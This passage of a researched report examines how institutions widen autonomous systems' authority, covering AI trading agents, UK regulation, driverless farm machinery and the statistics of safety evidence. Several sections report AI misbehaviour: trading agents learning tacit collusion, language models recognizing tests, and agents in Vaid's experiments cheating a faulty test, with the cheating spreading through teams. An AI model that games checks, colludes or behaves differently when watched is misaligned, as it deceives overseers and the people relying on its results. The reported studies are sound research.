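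That result is reassuring about imitation but less so about Breeden's concern, because the experiment gave each trader its own hint, which guaranteed some variety. A thousand agents built on one model and reading the same news might all sell at once without copying anyone. The models also herded when the researchers told them to maximize profit in conditions where following the crowd was profitable.

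Agents may also learn to avoid competing. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error. The programs earned more than they should have under competition, even though they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. In some conditions they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others they all wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable. Laws against collusion usually require an agreement, and these programs had made none. Simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, so neither study shows how often such behavior would occur in practice.

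### The Mills Review

The FCA published its review of AI in consumer finance in July 2026. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive who led it, drew on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. About one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Around 26% trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, though few realized that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

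The review describes five roles for a person working with AI, adapted from the scale by Feng and colleagues: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off key steps, while an observer sets limits in advance and watches the results. Mills found that existing rules work well for the first three roles and less well for the last two. For example, the UK's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. If an agent makes thousands of small decisions, consent given once at the start may not be enough, and the customer may lose money before noticing.

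Mills considered the risk to the whole financial system the most significant change. Many firms may depend on one AI supplier, or use similar models that all withdraw credit from the same customers. Agents could also keep moving their users' savings to whichever account pays most. That would help savers, but a bank could lose deposits very quickly if many agents chose the same rival.

One of the seven recommendations is to review, within three to six months, chatbots that influence financial decisions but fall outside the FCA's remit. Others include standards for agents' identity, authority and liability, and AI tools to help the FCA spot patterns across firms. None of the recommendations is binding, since the FCA's board and executives decide which to adopt.

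The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). That report is based on *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer. The FCA also wants to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

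In late November the FCA set out what it expects of companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to recognize a customer's agent and what it may do, and consider whether to accept its payments at all. A technology company may need FCA authorization if its agent arranges credit or gives financial advice, whatever the company calls itself. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA has also published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

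### Two consultations

Only the government can change some payment rules. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, acknowledges that current regulations "may not fully facilitate" agentic AI. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The Treasury has already committed to begin revoking the detailed identity-check rules so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. That would remove the fingerprint problem but would not decide who pays for an agent's mistake.

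The consultation closed on October 6, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The government intends to give details afterwards and to make any changes through secondary legislation, which is quicker to pass than an Act of Parliament.

On June 10, 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The board cannot make binding law, so its practices will affect firms only where national regulators apply them.

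### The case for keeping the existing rules

Many firms and regulators think finance already has most of the rules it needs. UK financial rules are largely technology-neutral, setting duties and outcomes whatever tools a firm uses. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that firms strongly prefer this approach to new AI-specific rules. No firm told Mills that the UK should change the regime that holds senior managers personally accountable.

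Their best argument is that rules for a particular technology soon go out of date. A law written in 2022 for chatbots that answer questions would have done little to govern agents that make payments. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying in June that "legislation will never keep up". The FCA says its broad principles allow it to keep pace, although a parliamentary committee has criticized the UK authorities' "wait-and-see" approach. Knight's case also supports the argument, because the SEC could punish the firm under a general rule on controls without one about old code.

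Firms have an interest in avoiding new obligations, so their preference is weak evidence on its own. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also reports that firms are uncertain about liability and consent when AI agents make payments, and it recommends common standards for both, with new legislation where necessary. Technology-neutral rules work best in trading and lending, where a regulated firm runs the system and is accountable for it. They work less well for a shopping agent supplied by a company the FCA may not regulate, under payment rules that require a fingerprint. General duties on each firm also cannot stop thousands of agents from selling at the same moment, even if each one complies, which is why markets have circuit breakers.

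## Farming: tractors, spraying, milking and greenhouses

Most autonomous farm machines, like most trading algorithms, never needed a permit to act on their own. Farmers can generally run machines on private land without registering them, and few strangers come near, so lawmakers saw little to forbid. Farmers also bear much of the loss from a machine's bad decisions, which gives them a reason to be careful about how much they delegate to it.

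Pesticide laws govern who may apply certain chemicals and how, regardless of the machine used, and aviation authorities regulate spray drones. A 1977 California rule requires an operator at the controls of every self-propelled farm machine, and growers and manufacturers have been trying to change it since 2018.

### Milking robots

Dutch farms installed the first commercial milking robots in 1992. A cow walks into the stall when she likes, usually for the feed it dispenses, and an electronic tag identifies her. The software checks how long ago the robot last milked her and how much milk she should have. If it is too soon, the gate opens and she leaves. Otherwise an arm locates her teats with a laser or camera, cleans them and attaches four cups, then removes each cup when the flow from that quarter of the udder drops. Sensors test the milk, and the robot keeps abnormal milk out of the tank.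 Nobody approves any of these steps, although the farmer gets a list of cows that need attention.

Jostein Vik and colleagues found that robots handled close to half of Norway's milk by 2018. The clearest measured benefit is less labor. In a survey of 217 Canadian farms that Tse, Barkema and colleagues published in 2018, farmers estimated that milking-related work fell from 5.2 to 2.0 hours a day after they switched to robots.

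### Sprayers and drones

A conventional sprayer covers the whole field with herbicide. John Deere's See & Spray carries cameras along its boom, and its software classifies each plant as crop or weed and opens only the nozzles above the weeds. A person usually still drives, but nobody could approve each burst of spray. Deere reported that farmers used the system on about 5 million acres in 2025 and cut their herbicide use by nearly half on average. That figure does not measure how well the system controlled weeds. A weed that the software misses can shed thousands of seeds, and the farmer may not discover the error until the following year.

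Spray drones make fewer decisions about the crop. The pilot marks out the field and sets the dose, and the drone follows a planned route, adjusts its height to the ground, avoids obstacles and returns to refill. The Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that about 400,000 farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. In Chinese wheat trials published in 2019, Guobin Wang and colleagues found that a drone could control pests and disease about as well as a person with a knapsack sprayer, but was less effective at the lowest spray volume.

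Regulators have been slower to allow drone spraying than the technology might permit. The European Union generally bans aerial spraying, with exceptions. California's pesticide regulator began work on new drone rules in the fall of 2025, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026). The regulator first planned to put off rules for commercial applicators until 2028, but agreed to include them after farm groups objected.

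### Driverless tractors

A driverless tractor has limited autonomy. The farmer chooses the field, the job and the settings. Satellite positioning keeps the tractor within an inch or two of its path, and software checks camera images for obstacles. If the software detects something it cannot identify, the tractor stops and a person looks at the images.

These machines are much less common than milking robots. Orchard sprayers made by the California company GUSS are among the more established, and Rice Farming reports that one person in a pickup can monitor up to eight of them. Manufacturers mostly publish hours of operation. In a 2022 letter reproduced by Precision Farming Dealer, their trade association cited more than 8,000 hours for 18 machines from Raven and more than 10,000 for Blue White Robotics. It also said that more than 900 driverless mining trucks had caused no lost-time injuries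 through a system fault. The mining record is impressive, but it may not carry over to farming, because mines control who enters and a vegetable field at harvest is full of people on foot.

### Greenhouses run by software

Greenhouse computers have opened vents and run heaters for decades, following targets that a grower sets. Newer software chooses the targets as well. It predicts how the crop will respond to light, heat, carbon dioxide and water, weighs the cost of energy against the price of the produce, and picks the settings that should earn the most. Growers can buy such software, but most still set the targets themselves.

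The best comparison of AI with human growers comes from contests at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. In 2018, five teams used AI to grow cucumbers remotely for four months, each in a 96-square-meter compartment, while experienced growers managed another by hand. Silke Hemming and colleagues reported that one of the five teams outperformed the growers. The next contest ran for six months with cherry tomatoes, and the winning team again made a higher net profit than the growers.

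Teams could change their algorithms during those two contests, so the results do not show what software can do unattended. A later contest with lettuce did not allow such changes. All the compartments were small, and people still did much of the physical work. Even so, climate control is a good candidate for letting software decide on its own, because a poor setting rarely injures anyone and the grower can correct it the same day. Some failures, such as a vent that stays shut on a hot afternoon, need a separate alarm.

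### California's operator rule

The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces the California rule, and a separate seven-member Standards Board writes it. Berg (2022), a Cal/OSHA official, dates the first version to about 1960 in the memo *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*. The 1977 wording requires any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may instead walk beside a machine that follows a furrow, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls with a good view of the machine's path and nearby workers, and the machine may go no faster than 2 miles per hour.

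Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was a response to rollovers and to drivers jumping off moving machines. Federal safety rules contain no equivalent, and *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape* (Deffebach, 2020) found no sign of one in other states.

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers filed the first petition in November 2018, asking the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow driverless machines as long as farmers followed the manufacturer's instructions. This would have let the companies selling the machines set the safety conditions. The board denied the petition in May 2019 because there was very little safety data (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, 2019). A draft of the decision would have set up an advisory committee, but the board removed the committee from the final version.

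Cal/OSHA then negotiated for 19 months with Monarch Tractor, a Californian company that made electric tractors that could drive themselves. In August 2021 it granted Monarch an experimental variance (an exemption for a trial) at two vineyards. The trial had stage gates, which are measured results that a system must reach before it gets more authority. Monarch first had to complete 500 hours with an operator on board, then another 500 hours over at least a year with an operator supervising remotely.

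In December 2021, before the trial ended, Monarch petitioned the board to let any manufacturer follow a similar path. Under its proposal, a tractor would advance only if there had been no injuries or close calls, and would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet. The manufacturer would certify its own results. This proposal was more careful than the first, but it would give manufacturers a reason not to record close calls, because a single one would prevent them from advancing.

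Berg recommended denial. Monarch had reported 590 hours of autonomous operation with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries, which Cal/OSHA considered too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. The detection count also does not show how many separate encounters occurred. Inspectors who visited in February 2022 found that workers had been taken out of the test field, which defeated the purpose of testing whether the tractor could avoid them.

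The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the petition by 4 votes to 3 on June 16, 2022, calling rulemaking "premature" before the trial had finished. Its own staff had recommended a committee to discuss issues such as emergency stops and how reliably the machines must detect people. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, several members also objected that neither vineyard had a union. The dissenters did not want to wait until 2026 for the trial to end, and one, Nola Kennedy, argued that the board could already use data from other states and manufacturers.

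### The empty-field memo and the advisory committee

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA conditionally dropped its opposition to driverless machines. The agency explained in a memo that a field without employees is not a workplace under its jurisdiction, so a driverless tractor may run there, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. For fields with people in them, the agency suggested collecting data with machines under 500 pounds, with 20 horsepower and a top speed of 2 miles per hour. These conditions are probably impossible to meet, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. Even the slim robots that treat mildew with ultraviolet light in one Mendocino County vineyard weigh about 900 pounds, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

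That November the board finally created an advisory committee, whose goals began with a plan for collecting data. Its 26 members came from unions, farm groups, manufacturers, universities and state agencies, and they met three times between March and August 2025. Board staff then set out four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
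- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for driverless cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve every machine before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule and rely on variances.

Staff favored requiring approval for every machine used where workers are present. Farm groups replied that the agency already had a long backlog and that start-ups could not survive a wait of a year or more. On November 20, 2025, the board declined to vote and told the committee to find a faster solution, according to *California Advocacy* (2025), published by the manufacturers' association AEM. The day before, Monarch had filed layoff notices for 97 workers.

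The Mendocino Voice found no item on autonomous equipment in any board agenda from January through August 2026, and no formal notice of rulemaking. Monarch's variance was due to expire that August unless Cal/OSHA extended it. After Monarch collapsed, the agency said that the variance remained in place for now and that it was evaluating requests involving two other companies, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter. The board had therefore waited four years for evidence from a single trial, run by a company that had since failed.

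### Data before trials, trials before data

Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law". The board wants a record of driverless work among people before it will change the rule, but the rule prevents such work. The empty-field memo does not solve this, because hours in empty fields can show that a tractor keeps to its path but not that it detects workers.

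Other states could supply the data California lacks, but their accident reports rarely distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, told the committee that hours without an incident matter less than what the machine encountered and how it responded, according to Agri-Pulse. Manufacturers could provide records of these encounters from the cameras on their machines. John Deere proposed adding simulations, which can repeat dangerous encounters without endangering anyone, but their usefulness depends on how closely the simulated workers resemble real ones.

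A variance remains the most direct solution. Cal/OSHA could require a trial to have trained, paid volunteers working near the machine and an observer close enough to stop it, and could let a union or an independent body collect the reports. How many hours such a trial needs is a separate question, but the Monarch trial failed mainly because its hours of operation provided the wrong kind of evidence.

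### The case for keeping an operator

Many Californian farmworkers walk beside moving machinery. Berg mentions crews harvesting lettuce, broccoli and corn, and others laying irrigation lines, work in which a machine can crush someone in seconds. Dust can cover a camera and humidity can fog its lens. In Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*, Jassy Grewal of the food workers' union argued that people in front of or behind a tractor face a significant risk if something goes wrong and no safety operator is aboard.

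Union members on the board made a stronger argument, that a farm's clean safety record could partly reflect unreported near misses. Many farmworkers are immigrants without a union, and they may not report a near miss if they fear losing their jobs. Obstacle detectors also would not protect workers from a faster pace of work. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that a Cal/OSHA official has warned that robots could force people to work faster, increasing the risk of heat illness and strain.

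However, removing the driver eliminates two risks to that person. Tractor rollovers are the leading cause of fatal accidents on farms, and a driver pulling a sprayer may breathe in pesticide. But a rollover bar and a fastened seat belt already prevent almost all rollover deaths, so farms can get much of this benefit without autonomy. Autonomy's benefit to the driver is greatest for spraying, which farms can also do with nobody else in the field.

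The evidence supports keeping the rule, for now, for heavy machines near crews on foot. It gives much less support to applying the rule to a slow robot weighing a few hundred pounds. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, has said any new rule will need to distinguish between the two.

### European, international and Australian rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, allows machines to run without a driver, though some must have a supervisor. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with protective barriers or devices, or carry equipment that detects people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The supervisor must receive enough information to know what the machine is doing and be able to stop it remotely, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. An outside body must assess safety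 components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. The regulation excludes tractors approved under the EU's separate law on farm vehicles, so it mainly affects field robots and other self-propelled machines.

ISO 18497 is a voluntary international standard for automated farm machinery. According to Berg's summary, the 2018 edition requires a machine to detect people and obstacles, stay within its working area, check that the way is clear before moving, and enter a safe state and raise an alarm if something enters the danger zone. The California board's staff noted that the standard sets no specific benchmarks. A 2024 edition added separate parts on obstacle protection, operating zones and testing.

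A draft of the standard included a test in which machines had to detect a barrel-shaped object. In 2016 Kim Steen and colleagues trained a neural network that found the barrel with 99.9% precision in row crops but ignored people in the same images, so a machine could have passed the test and still driven into a worker.

Australian grain growers and machinery suppliers published a voluntary code of practice in 2021. It shows farmers and suppliers how to assess the risks of a particular machine on a particular site. Australian employers have a general legal duty to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and the code helps them meet it.

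| | Legal force | Who must control or supervise | Protection for people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| California rule | Binding on employers | An operator at the controls, unless no employees are present | The operator's attention |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding on manufacturers from 2027 | A supervisor, who may be remote | A protected zone or obstacle detection |
| ISO 18497 | Voluntary | A local or remote operator | Detection, an alarm and a safe state |
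| Australian code | Voluntary, beside a binding general duty | Depends on the risk assessment | Measures the farm chooses for the site |

California could adopt the European terms for supervision without waiting for more data, but doing so would not show whether detection works around crouching workers and in tall crops. The Australian approach is better suited to large grain farms with few people than to a Californian lettuce harvest.

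### Risks other than injury

A driverless sprayer protects its operator from chemicals, but its spray can still harm neighbors, streams and bees. A person in the cab may notice a shift in the wind or a leaking hose. A sprayer with no one aboard needs wind and pressure sensors, and it must stop automatically when their readings leave the permitted range. It also cannot easily detect the wrong product in its tank, so a person should confirm the chemical and dose before each job.

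The danger with milking robots is that a farmer sees each animal less often. Software must spot mastitis, a painful udder infection, from changes in the milk. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of healthy milkings, a herd of 120 cows, each milked two to three times a day, would produce about three false alarms daily, and a busy farmer may start to ignore them. In a Swiss case reported in 2024, criminals locked the computer connected to a farm's milking robot. The robot kept milking, but the farmer lost access to the herd data and did not learn in time that a pregnant cow's calf had died. The cow also had to be put down.

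Satellite failures can stop many farms at once. Positioning precise enough for planting relies on correction signals as well as navigation satellites. In April 2023 a fault on one communications satellite cut off these signals for farmers in Australia and New Zealand during seeding. In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in two decades disrupted positioning while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, estimated that the affected farms lost an average of about $17,000 each.

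Monarch designed its tractors to stop if they lost their position, which protects anyone nearby but halts planting. Planting with poor positioning may be worse, because machines that later weed or fertilize the field follow the recorded rows and could damage plants a few inches out of place. A farm that plants autonomously therefore needs a second source of positioning corrections, or a tractor with a seat and someone who can still drive it.

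Dependence on one supplier makes such failures harder to fix. A barn built around one brand of milking robot is expensive to convert, and cows cannot wait days for a technician. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it unlawfully restricted farmers' ability to repair their own equipment, which Deere denied. Making autonomous machines easier to repair carries a safety risk, however, because a replacement camera from another company could change how well a tractor detects people. The company responsible for a tractor's software may also disappear years before the tractor wears out, as Monarch's collapse showed. Before buying, a farmer should find out whether the machine works without the supplier's servers and who would provide safety updates if the supplier failed.

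## Gathering enough evidence before widening authority

An institution that widens a system's authority in steps has to decide how many good results justify each step. Utah asks Doctronic for 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of drugs, while Cal/OSHA thought 590 hours of driverless tractor work were too few. These numbers are hard to interpret without working out which failure rates they rule out.

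### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single case goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a poor system can have a lucky run. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or, taking logarithms:

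*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

250 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%. A system that harms one patient in 100 would get through 250 cases without a failure about 8% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. After one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. The table gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after each result.

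| Independent cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

### Agreement with doctors

Measured agreement rates are uncertain too. If a system agrees with its reviewers in 95% of 250 cases, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. Luck can decide whether a system passes a stage gate. Legion's psychiatric software needs more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, so it can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine.

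The agreement rate also measures how often the software matches doctors' opinions, not how patients fare. The software and the doctor can both miss something that isn't in the patient's record, and when they disagree, the software may be right. Reviewers who see the software's recommendation first may lean toward it, which raises the agreement rate without making patients safer.

To find out whether patients do well, a health service has to follow them, and in much larger numbers. Suppose 2% of patients on a drug normally have a serious complication within a year, and the service wants to know whether automated renewals raise that to 3%. It would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Agreement is still worth measuring because a low agreement rate can reveal a bad system within weeks.

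### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applies the same calculation to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years.

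Proving that driverless cars are safer takes much longer if some deaths occur. If their death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer. If it were only 5% lower, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to prove a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

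*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that approximation, but the objection matters if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If they cut deaths by 80%, about as much as Waymo's cars have cut injuries, an exact calculation puts the required distance at about 580 million miles, with at most two deaths.

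Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock specified, but not without deaths. NBC Bay Area reported that the first fatal crash involving a car with nobody at the wheel happened in San Francisco in January 2025. In that crash, a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had legally stopped, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car that was slowing to turn, according to the company's crash report to NHTSA. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another driver then struck and killed the fallen rider and fled. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, as cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The death of the pedestrian Elaine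 Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 involved an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard.

According to these accounts, a person rather than the Waymo car set off each of the three crashes. The Dallas death came after the period covered by the 271.3 million miles, so only two deaths count towards the rate. They give an upper bound of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate in 2013. Leaving out crashes that other people caused would lower the bound to about 1.1, but for a fair comparison the human rate would also have to exclude deaths in crashes that a blameless driver could not avoid.

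Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, but it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, but they come from the company and depend on how realistic the simulations are.

Separating injuries from deaths helps settle a public dispute over whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argues that nobody knows yet. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies by citing Waymo's mandatory crash reports and public data. The reply is right about injuries. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo's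 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. But Zipper is right that nobody knows yet about deaths, or about Waymo's competitors, since no one can calculate a crash rate for a company that does not publish its mileage.

### Choosing the comparison

All these calculations need a benchmark. Waymo's published statistics use the average local driver because mileage data on sober drivers is lacking. Before releasing software, the company also tests it against a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. A stricter benchmark does not always change the result much. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent-model human-driven cars.

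Benchmarks also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars became safer.

The most useful comparison is with what would happen to the same people if the institution did not give the system authority. They might see an average doctor with an ordinary workload, or get no treatment at all. The best professional is a fair benchmark only where one is available, as in a hospital that could send a scan to either software or its own specialist. The institution should choose the comparison before it sees the results, because the choice can determine whether the system passes.

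A trial can also test for "non-inferiority", meaning that the system is not worse than people by more than a set margin. This can require fewer cases if the system is actually better. Somebody still has to decide how much extra harm the margin allows and justify that choice to the people who might be harmed.

### Silent trials, randomized trials and safety cases

In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its decisions. Staff first freeze the software version and define what will count as a failure. Professionals handle each case as usual, without seeing the software's answer. Afterwards, independent reviewers examine the cases where the software and the professionals disagreed, and a random sample of those where they agreed, without knowing which decisions came from the software. The trial adds no risk for patients, and it tests the system on the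 kind of incomplete and untidy records it will process in actual use.

A silent trial cannot show what the software's decision would have led to. If the software would have refused a refill that the doctor granted, nobody learns how the patient would have managed without the drug. Test drives with a safety driver have the same weakness, because once the driver takes over, engineers can only estimate whether the car would have crashed.

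A randomized trial deals with this by assigning cases to the system at random and comparing the results. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, but some of these might never have caused harm. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was more informative. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which was enough to show non-inferiority. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial is strong evidence for using AI as decision support but only indirect evidence for giving it autonomous authority.

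When a failure is too rare or too dangerous for either kind of trial, a developer can make a safety case. Waymo starts from the claim that its system poses no unreasonable risk, breaks that risk down into possible hazards, and sets a criterion for each one that the system must meet before release. It later checks this process against crash statistics. In a safety case for prescribing software, a developer might claim that the software never renews a certain drug for a pregnant patient without involving a doctor, and support this with staged cases and an inspection of the code.

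The developer usually writes the safety case, which is its weakness. In 2006 a fire on a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, killed all 14 people aboard. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute a safety case, and the developer should state in advance what finding would make it withdraw the system.

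### When a good record stops applying

A software update can make a system's earlier record unreliable. Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the combined figures cannot show that the newest version is safe. If every update reset the count, a clinic with 2,500 cases a month would need a year without changes to collect 30,000. A more practical approach is to rerun a large set of past and difficult cases on each new version, then release it to a few users before the rest. An update that changes how the system decides should also go through a new silent trial.

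A system that performs well in one place may do worse in another. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 28,000 patients at a Michigan hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco, and it found no clear difference in Austin, where the sample was small.

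The rule of three counts only encounters with the hazard in question, so even a large trial can provide little evidence about rare cases. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop. A trial of 250 patients would include about five of them, and five correct stops would rule out only failure rates above 45%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the clinic would need about 300 such cases, all handled correctly and most of them probably staged. California's empty-field tractor tests have the same weakness.

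Results are also not independent when every machine runs the same software. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Millions of ordinary miles had provided little evidence about how any of them would handle a closed ramp.

Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it, as US regulators revealed in 2015. A language model might do something similar without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognizes tests will not necessarily behave worse outside them, but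 its good test results are less reassuring. Institutions can make tests harder to spot by building them from real cases, and they can compare the results with records of live use.

### Agents among other agents

An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

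When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

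Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

When a cheat is accepted, other agents may take that as permission to cheat, or they may simply learn a method that passes. Both explanations are probably partly true. Agents copied the same code much more often when the record labeled it "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected".

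These percentages may not carry over to prescriptions or payments. All the tasks were programming problems, most experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, an institution that has tested a purchasing agent on its own should test it again where it can see other agents' work, including bad work that a check has wrongly accepted. The institution should also treat a change in the agents around the purchasing agent much like a software update.

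### The cost of waiting

Waiting for more evidence also does harm, because people continue to die in crashes and run out of tablets during a trial. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve with use, saving an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 to allow nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios examined.

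Those results depend on the cars improving and the public tolerating early deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who worked on both RAND studies, warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry. RAND also discloses that her spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company. More basically, the model treats the 10% improvement as known. Proving it from deaths alone would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who approves cars at the 10% stage has to rely on injury rates, simulations and judgment, and could be approving cars that are slightly worse than people.

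An institution can widen a system's authority sooner if each step is small enough that even the worst plausible failure rate would be tolerable. After 250 cases without a failure, the rate could still be 1.2%, so the next 1,000 cases might include about 12 failures. If these would be late refills or refundable purchases that reviewers find within days, the step is reasonable and provides evidence for the next one. If each could be a death, the system should stay under prior approval while its record grows.

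## Supervising a system that acts alone, and stopping it

Prior approval becomes expensive as a service grows. If a national service receives 100,000 renewal requests a month and a physician spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 5,000 hours a month, enough to occupy about 31 full-time reviewers. Supervision costs less when people look at fewer cases or only at totals.

| Form of supervision | What people look at | Staff for 100,000 requests a month | Errors it tends to miss |
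|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Every case, before it takes effect | About 31 | Those a hurried reviewer waves through |
| Review of exceptions | Cases the software escalates | About 9, if it escalates 28% | Those the software does not notice |
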